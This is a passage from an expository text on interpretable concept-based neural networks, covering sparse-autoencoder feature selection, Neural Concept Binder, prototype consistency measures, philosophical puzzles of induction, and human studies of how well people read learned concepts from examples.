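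Wang and colleagues describe concepts like the second as incompatible with human intuition, though they could still interpret them. Such concepts are close to what we have called unnamed concepts. Few people would list "no circle at the top" as a feature of a 7, but anyone can understand it once they have seen what happens without it. Examples alone might not have been enough to identify the concept, because 7s have many things in common besides a missing circle.

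The pairwise loss also rewards the network for giving every photograph of a species the same concepts, even if a bird is facing away and its breast is hidden. BotCL doesn't need Koh and colleagues' species-wide attribute labels, but its use of species names may cause the same problem as those labels.

### Picking features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts in the embeddings of a network that someone has already trained. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and describes each embedding as a mixture of a few of them:

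rebuilt embedding = strength of feature 1 × direction 1 + strength of feature 2 × direction 2 + …

Training makes the rebuilt embedding as close as possible to the original while keeping most strengths at zero. A common way to do this is to minimise

rebuilding error + λ × (sum of all the strengths)

where λ sets how much the autoencoder should economise. The list of features can be much longer than the embedding, because any one input uses only a few of them.

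Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the autoencoder has learned three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1). It can rebuild the embedding (1.6, 0.8) exactly as 1 × A + 1 × B, or as 1.6 × A + 0.8 × C. The strengths add up to 2 in the first case and 2.4 in the second, so training favours the first. This preference depends only on the total strength, so A and B may not match concepts that people would recognise, such as "stripes" and "beak".

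A typical list has thousands of features, far too many for an overseer to read. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, select the few that a task needs. They start with a list of 8,192 features for image patches, and train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the same embeddings. Then they build up the bottleneck one feature at a time:

1. Find the images on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's.
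2. In those images, find the patches that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck.
3. List the unused features that respond most strongly to those patches.
4. Add the feature whose strengths, across all the images, best match the part of the teacher's output that the bottleneck can't yet reproduce.

On a set of ten easily distinguished classes, the eleventh round of selection added a feature for toothed chains, which helped identify chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped identify golf balls. Selection stops when the bottleneck nearly matches the teacher or stops improving.

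| Task | Concepts kept | Accuracy compared with the teacher | Consistency of each concept's patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 varied classes | 34 | +0.3 points | 0.44 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 0.34 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 | 0.40 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 0.27 |
| 7 skin lesions | 447 | −2.2 | 0.29 |

The last column measures the similarity of the patches that activate a concept most strongly, and higher is better. On the first task, the bottleneck needed only 34 concepts to match the teacher. It often needs fewer for an individual image, because Stammer and colleagues also train the last step to work with only the first few concepts selected. The model reached 90% confidence on one gorilla image after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% on a difficult image of a polar bear.

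However, accuracy is weak evidence that these concepts are good. When Stammer and colleagues picked features at random, the bottlenecks had 231 concepts on average instead of 145, and were still only 2.1 points less accurate than the teacher. On the first task, they were as accurate as the teacher. A couple of hundred arbitrary features can contain enough information to identify a chainsaw even if none of them represents a part of it. The random features were less consistent, though, scoring 0.27 rather than 0.36.

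Selection also can't correct a teacher model that relies on the wrong features. If the teacher recognises a lesion by the ruler a doctor placed beside it, a ruler feature will help the bottleneck match the teacher. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck will reproduce such a shortcut, but they expect people to spot it more easily in a short list of features.

### From 2,048 numbers to 16 symbols

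*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes a system that discovers concepts without even class labels and stores them as examples that people can edit. Its developers tested it on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. In a simpler version of the scenes, only shape, colour and position vary.

The system first separates each picture into objects and each object into factors. An encoder gives every object its own list of 2,048 numbers, called a slot, and divides the slot into 16 blocks for the full scenes or eight for the simpler ones. Ideally, one block holds the object's colour, another its shape, and so on. The encoder learns without labels for the factors, by reconstructing the picture from the slots, and its design encourages it to keep different factors in different blocks.

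Next, a clustering program takes each block in turn and looks for dense groups in that part of the encoding across many training objects. The number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance. Each group becomes a concept, named with a letter for the block and a number for the group, such as H5. The system stores the group's average and several typical members under that name.

To describe a new object, the system compares each block with the stored examples for that block and copies the symbol of the nearest one. This is the nearest-case rule, except that the averages also count as cases. This reduces the object's 2,048 numbers to at most 16 symbols.

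For example, suppose the blocks have only two numbers each, and block H has these stored examples:

| Stored example | Concept |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | H1 |
| (1, 0) | H1 |
| (4, 0) | H2 |
| (2, 3) | H3 |

A new object at (2, 1.4) is 1.6 from the H3 example and 1.7 from the nearer H1 example, so it becomes H3. The symbol doesn't show how slight the difference is. It also doesn't show whether the object is close to any example, because every object gets the symbol of its nearest example, however far away that is.

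Replacing the original numbers with symbols loses little information. In the full scenes, a simple classifier trained on 2,000 labelled objects identified an object's properties correctly 97.3% of the time from the symbols, compared with 98.9% from the original numbers. With only 20 labelled objects, the classifier did better with the symbols, at 88.6% compared with 79.1%. Storing typical members as well as averages helped a little, but by less than the results varied between training runs.

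The system found far more concepts than there are properties. The full scenes have 15 shapes, colours, sizes and materials in total, but a single block could contain dozens of concepts. Blocks with many more than that either held nothing useful or recorded an object's position, which varies smoothly and so has no natural groups.

### Inspecting and editing the concepts

*Neural Concept Binder* lists four ways to find out what a concept such as H5 means:

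- Implicit inspection shows examples of H5, either the stored ones or other objects that received the same symbol.
- Comparative inspection answers "why H5 and not H1?" by showing examples of both.
- Interventional inspection replaces an object's block with a stored example of another concept and redraws the picture.
- Similarity inspection shows which concepts lie close together in the encoding.

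The first two methods leave the overseer to guess what the examples have in common. The third is more useful because it changes one thing and shows the result. In one model, replacing block 2 with an example of a different concept changed the object's shape, but replacing it with another example of the same concept did not. This is good evidence that block 2 holds shape. But the method depends on a decoder that can produce convincing images, and these are much easier to produce for coloured cubes than for birds.

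Inspecting the similarity between concepts checks the encoder rather than the concepts. If two concepts look quite different to a person but lie close together in the encoding, the encoder has probably failed to capture the difference, and better clustering won't fix that.

The overseer can edit the concepts by changing the stored examples, without retraining. If H1 and H3 both turn out to be purple, she can merge them by relabelling every H3 example as H1. She can delete an example that doesn't belong in H1, or remove a whole concept by deleting all its examples. She can also add examples to a concept or create a new concept from her own examples.

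Deleting a concept moves its objects to the nearest remaining concepts. If we delete H3 in our small example, the object at (2, 1.4) moves to H1. An overseer who removes a bad concept therefore also widens the concepts around it, and she won't notice unless she looks at their members again.

Examples can supply a distinction that clustering missed. The developers simulated a user who wanted to know whether an object was on the left or the right. The encoder had recorded positions, but the clustering had divided them into clusters that didn't correspond to either side. The simulated user could sort all the clusters into two groups, or discard them and supply some examples of "left" and "right" instead. Both worked in the one model they tried, and the second takes less inspection. An expert who can't put a concept into words could also supply her own examples, provided that the encoder had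 recorded what she was responding to.

### Solving a Sudoku made of pictures

The developers tested whether the discovered concepts were good enough for exact reasoning by replacing the digits in Sudoku puzzles with pictures of objects. In one puzzle, every 1 might be a yellow sphere. The solver receives up to ten example pictures for each digit, and a simple classifier learns to translate the symbols into digits. An ordinary Sudoku program then fills in the empty cells. Each puzzle starts with 51 pictures, and a single misread picture can make it unsolvable.

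With ten examples per digit, a solver using the discovered concepts solved about 50% of the puzzles, compared with about 61% using concepts from a network trained on labelled properties. The two results may be closer than they sound, and the individual pictures were probably easy to read, because if mistakes were independent, a solver would need to read about 98.7% of pictures correctly to solve half the puzzles.

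Those two figures average two kinds of puzzle with opposite results. In puzzles with the simpler objects, the model with discovered concepts solved 63%, compared with 44% for the supervised network. In puzzles with the full range of objects, it solved only 38%, compared with 78%. Its results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 27 points for both kinds of puzzle, whereas the supervised network's results were stable. Discovering concepts can evidently work very well, but not reliably enough to depend on a single training run.

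The developers then tried editing the concepts, comparing edits by GPT-4, a vision-language model, with edits they describe as human. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Puzzles and concepts | 1 example per digit | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler objects, unedited | 6 | 47 | 55 | 63 |
| Simpler objects, edited by GPT-4 | 35 | 48 | 54 | 62 |
| Simpler objects, "human" edits | 54 | 64 | 67 | 70 |
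| Full range, unedited | 0 | 12 | 27 | 38 |
| Full range, edited by GPT-4 | 1 | 16 | 22 | 28 |
| Full range, "human" edits | 3 | 36 | 45 | 49 |

The "human" was a program that learned to predict the true properties of objects from the symbols, then deleted the concepts that hadn't helped. It did not merge any. To learn which concepts mattered, it used the kind of labels that discovery is meant to make unnecessary. The large gains in the table therefore show how much an overseer could achieve by deletion if she knew which concepts mattered, but not whether a person looking at examples would know.

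Deleting useless symbols helps most when examples are scarce. With one picture of each digit, the classifier can't determine whether a symbol for colour or one for position identifies the digit. Deleting the useless symbols leaves fewer wrong ones for it to rely on.

GPT-4 helped for the same reason when there were one or three examples, but it made results worse with five or ten, especially in the harder puzzles. It described the objects inconsistently, and the developers think this caused informative concepts to be removed or merged. A newer model would probably describe coloured cubes more reliably.

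The procedure has a limitation that a better model would not fix. GPT-4 listed properties such as shapes and colours and described each stored example in those terms. If the examples of a concept shared no listed property, the procedure deleted the concept. That makes sense for cubes and spheres, where the words cover everything relevant. But the procedure would also delete an unnamed or tacit concept, because there is no word for what its examples share.

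### Concepts that turn out to be mixtures

The developers also trained a classifier to sort objects into three classes using the symbols, and found which symbols it relied on. They looked at the examples for each symbol to see what it meant.

| True rule for the class | What the symbols showed | Reading of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| large grey cube | grey; red or grey; large; grey; grey | a large grey object |
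| small metal cube | cube; small; small; small; small | a small cube |
| large blue sphere | sphere; blue; blue; small or blue; blue, green or purple | a blue sphere |

Each reading leaves out part of the rule, but the concepts may not be at fault. The classifier only had to tell these three classes apart, and "large and grey" is enough to separate the first from the other two. The examples helped show that the classifier had learned only part of the rule.

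Symbols that mix concepts are a more serious problem. H5, for example, covers both red and grey objects. This causes no confusion in this table, because three other symbols indicate grey and the reader can infer which colour H5 refers to. But an overseer who saw only that H5 had raised the score for a class would not know whether red or grey was responsible.

There are at least two possible explanations for "red or grey". The clustering program may have mistakenly merged two distinct groups, in which case the overseer could separate the stored examples into two concepts. Or the encoder may have found something that red and grey objects share in these pictures, such as how bright they look, and "red or grey" is just our best description of it. The stored examples look the same in either case. Swapping a red example and a grey one into the same object and redrawing it would help us decide between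 the explanations, because if the colour changes, the block still distinguishes red from grey.

The concept "small or blue" is probably harder to repair, because the encoder was supposed to keep size and colour in separate blocks. Relabelling examples can't separate two factors that the encoder has mixed, so the encoder needs more training.

Mixtures also make vetoes harder. In another experiment, all the large cubes in the first class were grey during training but could be any colour in the test, so grey was a confound. The classifier was 99% accurate on pictures with the confound and 79% accurate on pictures without it. Setting the grey concepts to zero and retraining the classifier largely fixed this. But grey can be spread over several symbols, as the table shows, and an overseer who wants to remove it has to find them all. H5 mixes grey with red, so she can't remove all the grey without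 losing some red.

### Adding names afterwards

People often want to name discovered concepts, since "H5" is hard to remember or discuss. In Koh and colleagues' model, the name "striped breast" comes first, so the network makes an error if it gives a plain breast a high score. A discovered concept is named afterward, to describe what the network already responds to, so if it responds to something the name doesn't cover, the name is wrong. An overseer who sees only the name and the score can't tell these two kinds of error apart.

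A quick way to name a concept is to find the words whose CLIP embeddings best match its examples, but this can easily miss the concept's limits. Stammer and colleagues instead use MAIA, a program that runs experiments on each concept, such as editing a picture to see whether the concept depends on a shape or a colour. MAIA still makes mistakes. It named one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the pictures that activated the concept seem to show chainsaw handles. The concept responded fairly consistently to mechanical things with handles, so the name was too specific. Stammer and colleagues leave verifying MAIA's names to future work.

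Someone who had kept the pictures would notice the chainsaws at once. People who see only the name miss the examples that don't fit it, which are often the most informative, and assume whatever they already associate with the words. The examples should therefore stay next to the name even after everyone has started using it. When a concept is a mixture, a name like "red or grey" at least makes that visible, while "reddish grey" would hide it.

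The time needed to name and check concepts depends on how many there are. If an overseer takes five minutes to study a concept's examples, try a few near misses and settle on a name, 34 concepts would take her about three hours. The 447 for skin lesions would take a week. All 8,192 features in the autoencoder would take about four months, and by then she would have forgotten how she had interpreted the early ones. She would also have to compare concepts with each other to find duplicates. This is the main argument for choosing concepts first and naming them later, as Stammer and colleagues do.

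A language model that has to deal with any subject needs more than a few dozen concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model that the company calls inherently interpretable. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the model splits its embeddings into about 33,000 concepts that it was trained to recognise, about 100,000 that it discovered, and a remainder for everything else. This design is looser than a strict bottleneck because information can bypass the concepts through the remainder, which is a form of leakage.

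To interpret a discovered concept, Guide Labs look at which words and word fragments it makes the model most likely to produce. If these have an obvious theme, the concept gets a label. Some concepts are quite specific. One covers British spellings, another the word "you" in six languages, and a third the broken characters that appear when a computer misreads a text file.

Guide Labs scored every concept with a coherence formula. Most discovered concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30, while scores for those the model had been trained to recognise centred on 0.35 to 0.45. A language model also rated how crisp the concepts were, and gave both groups about 7 or 8 out of 10. But it was given only each concept's label and top words, so its ratings can't show what else activates the concept. They can only show whether the label suits the strongest examples, which MAIA also got roughly right with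 the fuel nozzle. The company published a small game in which readers match labels to groups of words, but no results from people.

Checking the 100,000 discovered concepts at five minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work. Guide Labs say the model's output can be traced to its concepts, so an overseer could look up only those behind a particular answer, but she would be relying on labels that nobody had checked.

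Even a manageable number of concepts can be hard to check if they are vague. In Stammer and colleagues' study, one concept discovered in the skin lesion task, where a mistake would matter most, was "pale normal skin with fine light micro-texture". The ten pictures that activated it most strongly varied considerably, and even a dermatologist might not be able to tell what they had in common.

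## Do the same examples pick out the same concept for a person and for a network?

Ten pictures of pale skin can also share a texture, a camera and a kind of lighting. Every finite set of examples fits many concepts, so a person and a network can agree on every picture in a set and still disagree about the next one.

### One set of examples, many concepts

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone teaching the number two by pointing at two nuts and saying "two". The learner might think "two" is the name of that group of nuts. Pointing at another pair would correct this mistake, but the learner could always misunderstand in some other way.

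In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine described a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit parts" or "a stage in the life of a rabbit", and nobody can point at one of these without also pointing at the others.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Nelson Goodman (1955) made up the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green emerald examined before that date is therefore also grue. But if all emeralds are green, those first examined later will be green, whereas if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue.

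Goodman's puzzle matters more to an overseer than Quine's. In Quine's example, wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a network that detected one would give the same scores as a network that detected the other. But Goodman's "green" and "grue" eventually apply to different objects. Similarly, a network's labels could match a birder's on all her photographs because they came from one camera, and then differ when she buys a new one.

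### Why people usually guess right

People can learn words from a handful of examples. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum helped develop a theory of how they do this, in which more examples narrow the concept. In his number game, a concept is a set of numbers from 1 to 100, and the learner sees a few numbers from it. When the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64, most people think of powers of two rather than even numbers, though both concepts fit.

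Tenenbaum's size principle explains why. If someone draws the examples at random from the concept, then

probability of the examples = (1 / number of members) ^ (number of examples)

There are 6 powers of two above one and 50 even numbers, so the four examples favour "powers of two above one" over "even numbers" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Four even numbers drawn at random would rarely all be powers of two.

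The learner also has to consider how plausible each concept was before seeing any examples. Suppose she initially thinks "even numbers" is 20 times as likely as "powers of two above one". After seeing only the 2, she should still prefer "even numbers", by 2.4 to 1. After all four examples, she should prefer "powers of two above one" by about 240 to 1.

These starting opinions are essential because the size principle alone favours absurdly narrow concepts. The concept "2, 8, 16, 64 and nothing else" has only four members, so the examples favour it over "powers of two above one" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. People reject it because it seems arbitrary. The size principle doesn't help with "grue" either, since there is no reason to think there are fewer green things than grue ones. We prefer "green" because it was more natural to begin with.

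This explanation therefore assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the concept, and that the teacher and the learner find roughly the same concepts plausible. Either assumption may be false when the teacher is a neural network.

### When the examples are the strongest matches

People usually examine a discovered concept by looking at the cases that activate it most strongly. These cases are not a random sample, and the number game shows how they can be misleading. Suppose a network scores each number by how many times we can halve it before we reach an odd number. Every even number scores at least 1, and 64 has the highest score, 6. The six top-scoring numbers are 16, 32, 48, 64, 80 and 96.

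These six examples are also all the multiples of 16 up to 100. An overseer who took them for a random sample would favour "multiples of 16" over "even numbers" by (50/6)⁶, or about 335,000 to 1. She would be almost certain of the wrong concept, since the network responds to every even number. Once she knows how the examples were selected, they can't support those odds, because a network that responds to all even numbers in this way was bound to produce exactly these six.

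The same bias affects the patches that illustrate a PIP-Net prototype and the top words that Guide Labs use to label their concepts. ProtoConcepts could avoid some of it by showing the overseer a random selection of the patches inside a ball.

### What the network might be comparing

People and networks also differ in which resemblances they respond to. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people judge similarity largely by shape. Studies disagree about whether image networks rely more on texture, colour or shape, and the answer may depend on the network.

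Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether a network would use a property that people barely see. They chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed those species' photographs as JPEG files, which leaves faint marks in the images. A similar difference between species could arise by accident if the photographs of some species came from a different website. They then trained ProtoPNet on the compressed and uncompressed photographs together, using three different underlying networks.

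The networks got 80% to 82% of the test birds right when the test photographs were compressed in the same way as in training. When none of the test photographs had the extra compression, accuracy fell to between 45% and 50%. Half of the species had the same photographs in both tests, so the whole drop came from the other half. If the two halves had about the same number of photographs, accuracy on the species the networks had learned from compressed photographs fell by 63 to 72 percentage points.

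The compression marks seem to have helped the networks during training, presumably because they reveal which half of the species a bird belongs to. Networks of the same designs got only 76% to 80% right when Hoffmann and colleagues trained them on ordinary photographs.

An overseer would have seen none of this in the explanations. In the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues show, the network matches part of a compressed test photograph to a prototype of a similar-looking part, which seems sensible. When they feed in the uncompressed version, the similarity score drops sharply and the best-matching prototypes often change, although a person sees almost no difference between the two versions. The pictures suggest that the concept is a part of a bird, but the score also depends on compression.

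Hoffmann and colleagues set this trap deliberately, so their results don't tell us how often it happens in practice. They do show that a network's similarity can depend heavily on something that a display of examples can't communicate. (Hoffmann and colleagues also found that deliberate changes too slight for people to see can move a prototype's best match to an unrelated part of the bird.)

### Red feet or webbed feet?

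Nauta and colleagues looked for differences that people can see but might misinterpret. They trained a ProtoPNet on the birds and edited the photographs in five ways. They shifted the hue, reduced the saturation, reduced the contrast, warped the shapes with a wave, or smoothed away fine texture. For each prototype and photograph, they computed

importance of a property = similarity to the original photograph − similarity to the edited one

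To compare the properties fairly, they adjusted the edits so that each moved the network's embeddings by the same average distance. They then averaged each prototype's results over the training photographs, giving more weight to those that matched the prototype well.

An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a prototype scores 4.0 on a photograph with red feet and 1.5 after we shift the hue, so the importance of hue is 2.5. On a photograph where the feet are hidden, it scores 0.4 both before and after the shift, so the importance is 0. The plain average is 1.25. Weighting by the original scores gives (4.0 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 0) / 4.4, or about 2.3, which is closer to the importance of hue when the feet are visible.

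One real prototype showed red webbed feet. Hue mattered most and shape very little, though most people would probably take webbed feet to be the concept. The best matches from other species confirmed this, because they had red feet without webbing. Another prototype showed a red eye, yet hue was not especially important, and the best matches from other species had dark and light stripes around the eye.

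Prototypes that look alike can also differ in what they respond to. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much the same to people. For one test photograph, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, another on texture, and the other two on hue. Someone who looked only at the pictures might delete three of them as duplicates.

These tests are persuasive for individual prototypes but have limits. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing the texture could also alter the shape slightly. Their check on whether the importance scores generalise to new photographs is hard to interpret because they report no significant difference between training and test scores, yet give tiny p-values, which would normally indicate a difference. An overseer can also learn from the method that hue is important, but not which hue.

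Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, try to remove this ambiguity with a network that scores colour separately from shape and texture. One branch receives only a greyscale photograph. The other receives a tiny colour version and processes each pixel separately, so it can't detect shapes. The network multiplies the two branches' scores at each place in the image. If a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the combined score is 0.18, and the overseer can see that the colour didn't match. The display shows grey patches next to a bar of the colours that match the prototype.

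This answers the question about the red feet, because redness and webbing would get separate scores. But it doesn't separate shape from texture. Compression marks would also survive in a greyscale photograph, so they could mislead LucidPPN in the way Hoffmann and colleagues describe.

### Does a prototype stay on the same part?

Checking every prototype for colour and texture takes a lot of work. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, test whether a prototype matches the same part of the bird in different photographs. This test is simpler, and a program can run it on the whole network.

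For each prototype, a program draws a box, 72 pixels on each side, around the best match in every test photograph of the prototype's species. Annotators have marked the positions of 15 body parts, so the program can list the parts in the box. The prototype counts as consistent if the same part is in the box in at least 80% of the photographs, and the consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that pass. The stability score measures how often the box still contains exactly the same parts after the program adds random noise to the photograph.

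For example, the box for one prototype of the yellow-billed cuckoo contained the same part of the head 97% of the time. The box for another moved between the wing, belly and feet, and contained no part more than a third of the time.

Only 15% to 32% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, depending on the underlying network. Huang and colleagues blame part of this on the way ProtoPNet treats other species as a contrast set. Chipping sparrows and field sparrows have almost the same wing, so a prototype for the chipping sparrow's wing has to match one and ignore the other. When they let each prototype count only towards its own species, consistency rose from 53% to 68% with one underlying network. (Simpler changes, such as a different measure of similarity and a penalty for prototypes that resemble each other, had already raised it from 15%.)

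Carretero and colleagues collected most of the scores in the table when they tested OPAL. They left out Huang and colleagues' improved network, so its scores are added here, from the version that uses the same underlying network as ProtoPNet and ProtoPool.

| Design | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 62.1 | 70.8 |
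| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |

Later designs clearly improve on ProtoPNet, but progress has not been steady. OPAL (2026) is less consistent than Huang and colleagues' 2022 network, though the underlying networks differ. LucidPPN's consistency comes partly from its training, which ties each prototype to one body part using outlines from a separate program. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency 4 to 9 points higher than earlier work on four underlying networks. *ProtoQuant* (2026) still describes unstable prototypes as one of the most critical limitations of these designs.

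Huang and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally had more consistent prototypes, and they concluded that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. But measuring accuracy can't replace testing consistency. When Carretero and colleagues removed two components from OPAL that tie each prototype to a single place, accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, while consistency fell from 50.5% to 40.3%. LucidPPN has the highest consistency in the table but identifies fewer birds correctly than PIP-Net or OPAL.

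As with named concepts, a prototype that responds to the right part of the image may still not match a person's concept. Nauta and colleagues' prototype could respond to the feet every time and pass, though it detects redness rather than webbing. The box is also large enough to hold an eye, the beak and the forehead together, so a prototype can respond to different parts of the head in different images and still pass.

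The test can also reject a good concept. A prototype for stripes might match the breast in one photograph and the wing in another, wherever the stripes are clearest. A birder would easily understand this concept, but it would be scored as inconsistent. The measure works best for concepts that are body parts, and it needs annotations of those parts. *Tell me why* (2025) adapted both scores to FunnyBirds, another dataset with precise part annotations. No such annotations exist for most medical images, or for a sparrow that "looks wrong".

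### Near misses

If the examples alone fit too many concepts, we can also show cases that don't belong. The most useful are near misses, which differ from a real example in only one important respect. Patrick Winston introduced the term in the 1970s, when he taught a program to recognise arches built from blocks. A near miss for an arch might have two pillars that touch, with no gap between them.

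In the number game, the concepts "powers of two" and "powers of two above one" differ only in whether they include 1. The examples 2, 8, 16 and 64 favour the narrower concept by less than 2 to 1. If the teacher adds that 1 is not in the concept, that rules out the broader one. A contrast case picked at random from the 94 numbers outside the narrower concept would almost certainly not be 1. A near miss such as 1 also rules out every concept that includes it, whether or not the teacher chose the examples at random.

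A birder who wants the network to learn webbing should include near misses, such as red feet without webbing, in the contrast set, and webbed feet of other colours among the exemplars. Hoffmann and colleagues tried something similar with compression. They gave every training photograph a 50% chance of being compressed, so that compression was no longer associated with particular species. The networks then got 75% to 77% of the test birds right when the photographs of the original 100 species were compressed, and 76% to 78% when none were. The similarity scores became much less erratic, though some of the problem remained.

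A network's builders can also search for near misses to show an overseer who is trying to understand a learned concept. These are patches that look like the prototype to a person but get a low score. For the red-feet prototype, they might be black webbed feet.

But a near miss has to lack the feature that defines the concept. Species labels are a convenient way to find near misses, but they don't guarantee this. The field sparrow's wing, for example, shows almost exactly the same feature as the chipping sparrow's. A network trained to tell the two birds apart from that pair has to use some other difference, and the overseer may not notice which one.

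### Weaker matches and edited images

Including weaker matches can correct the bias of showing only the strongest ones. For the network that counts halvings, we could show one number for each score from 1 to 6, such as 22, 20, 40, 48, 96 and 64. An overseer who saw these numbers with their scores would rule out "multiples of 16". She might also notice that every number is even and that the scores rise with the number of halvings.

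This works less well with photographs. ProtoPNet gives every patch some similarity to every prototype, so its weakest matches may have nothing recognisable in common with the prototype. Weaker matches are most useful when still strong enough to affect an answer. Even then, they can't separate features that always occur together. If all the red feet in the data are webbed, photographs with middling scores won't show whether the colour or the webbing is responsible for the score.

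Edited images can separate them, because an editor can make webbed feet blue even if no such bird exists. When the edit is clean, this is the strongest of the three remedies, because the overseer can compare the same photograph and its score before and after a single property changes. The main risk is that the edited image looks so unlike the training data that the network behaves erratically, so Nauta and colleagues kept their edits modest.

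The harder problem is knowing what to edit. None of Nauta and colleagues' five edits was designed to reveal that a network had learned to recognise JPEG compression. Hoffmann and colleagues discovered this by comparing compressed and uncompressed versions of the same photograph, but they already knew what to look for. Near misses have the same limitation, since someone must suspect a difference before choosing a case that tests it. Weaker matches are less limited in this way, because the overseer can look through them without suspecting a particular difference.

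Edited images allow an overseer to compare her concept with a network's without putting hers into words. When Evans and colleagues removed the fine detail from mammograms, radiologists' first impressions became much less accurate, although nobody had asked them to describe what they were seeing. We could show the same edited images to a network that had learned from those radiologists' choices. If its scores hardly changed, the network would probably be using something different from the radiologists, even if it had matched their judgement on every original image.

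## How well do people read a concept from its examples?

Suppose an overseer studies the pictures for Nauta and colleagues' prototype of red webbed feet. She might learn to predict which new photographs it will match. She might also describe it as "red feet", notice that it is a poor concept because it leaves out the webbing, or realise that the network has predicted the wrong species. People can have one of these four abilities without the others, though studies often treat them as one kind of understanding. If nearly all the red feet in her photographs are webbed, she could predict most matches correctly while describing the concept as "webbed feet".

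### Predicting what a unit responds to

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict how single units in an image network respond. A unit is a part of the network that responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The examples were either real photographs or synthetic images generated to produce an extreme response.

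Ten people took part in the first experiment. They got 92% right with real photographs, 82% with synthetic pictures, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no examples. In a second experiment, with 23 people, accuracy was 73% with a single photograph and 91% with the full set of strong and weak examples. People who knew how such networks work did no better than people who didn't, so an overseer may not need technical training for this task.

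The task was as easy as possible, though, because the new photographs also came from the extremes. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a similar test with over 1,900 people and 767 units from nine networks. People scored about 80% with real photographs, and no newer or larger network was easier to read than the one Borowski and colleagues had used.

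Zimmermann and colleagues then made the new photographs slightly less extreme for two of the networks. Even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more than 99% of photographs do, people's accuracy dropped sharply with real examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. It kept falling as the photographs became less extreme. This is a serious problem for a bottleneck, which also uses moderate scores. An overseer who can predict only the strongest matches doesn't know much about what the concept contributes to most answers.

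Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another reason to distrust the high scores. They repeated the test but replaced the strong examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one network (62 participants) and 53.6% for another (46 participants). The weak examples still helped people rule out an option. If the examples all show corn, the new photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice, whatever the unit responds to.

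People had scored 83% and 80% on these networks with the proper examples. Elimination could therefore account for nearly a third of the first network's margin over guessing, and about an eighth of the second's. Knowing what a concept excludes is useful, as near misses show, but much less so when the overseer isn't choosing between two very different options.

People can also predict some of what activates the features of a sparse autoencoder in a language model. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) asked people to find the one text in a group that did not activate a feature. Accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features, where guessing would give 20%. It rose to 78% for the strongest activations and was lower, but still above chance, for weaker ones.

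Reading features this way is slow. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study that began with 21 participants and two features, one for leafless branches and one for water. Participants looked at five photographs for each feature, worked out what it represented, and predicted how strongly it would respond to each part of ten more. The two features took them 25 minutes on average. At that rate, the 34 concepts in Stammer and colleagues' smallest bottleneck would take about seven hours, compared with the three we estimated earlier.

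Many developers now use a language model instead of people to read concepts from their examples. *C²R* (2026) checked such a judge against three people on 30 features. The judge and the people agreed on 97.3% of individual predictions, but the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.74. That may be good enough for comparing autoencoders, but it doesn't measure whether the overseer who has to use a concept can read it.

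### Pointing to a concept and describing it

In their main study, Colin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features from six image networks on 377 people. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heat maps showing where it responded, and a synthetic picture. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence.

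The score for a click ranges from 0 to 100:

score = 50 × p / m, if p is less than m

score = 50 + 50 × (p − m) / (100 − m), otherwise

Here p is the percentage of the photograph where the feature responds more weakly than at the clicked spot, and m is the percentage where it responds more weakly than its average. For a feature that responds mainly to a bird's head, m might be 80. A click on the edge of the head, with p = 90, would score 75, and a click on the background, with p = 40, 25.

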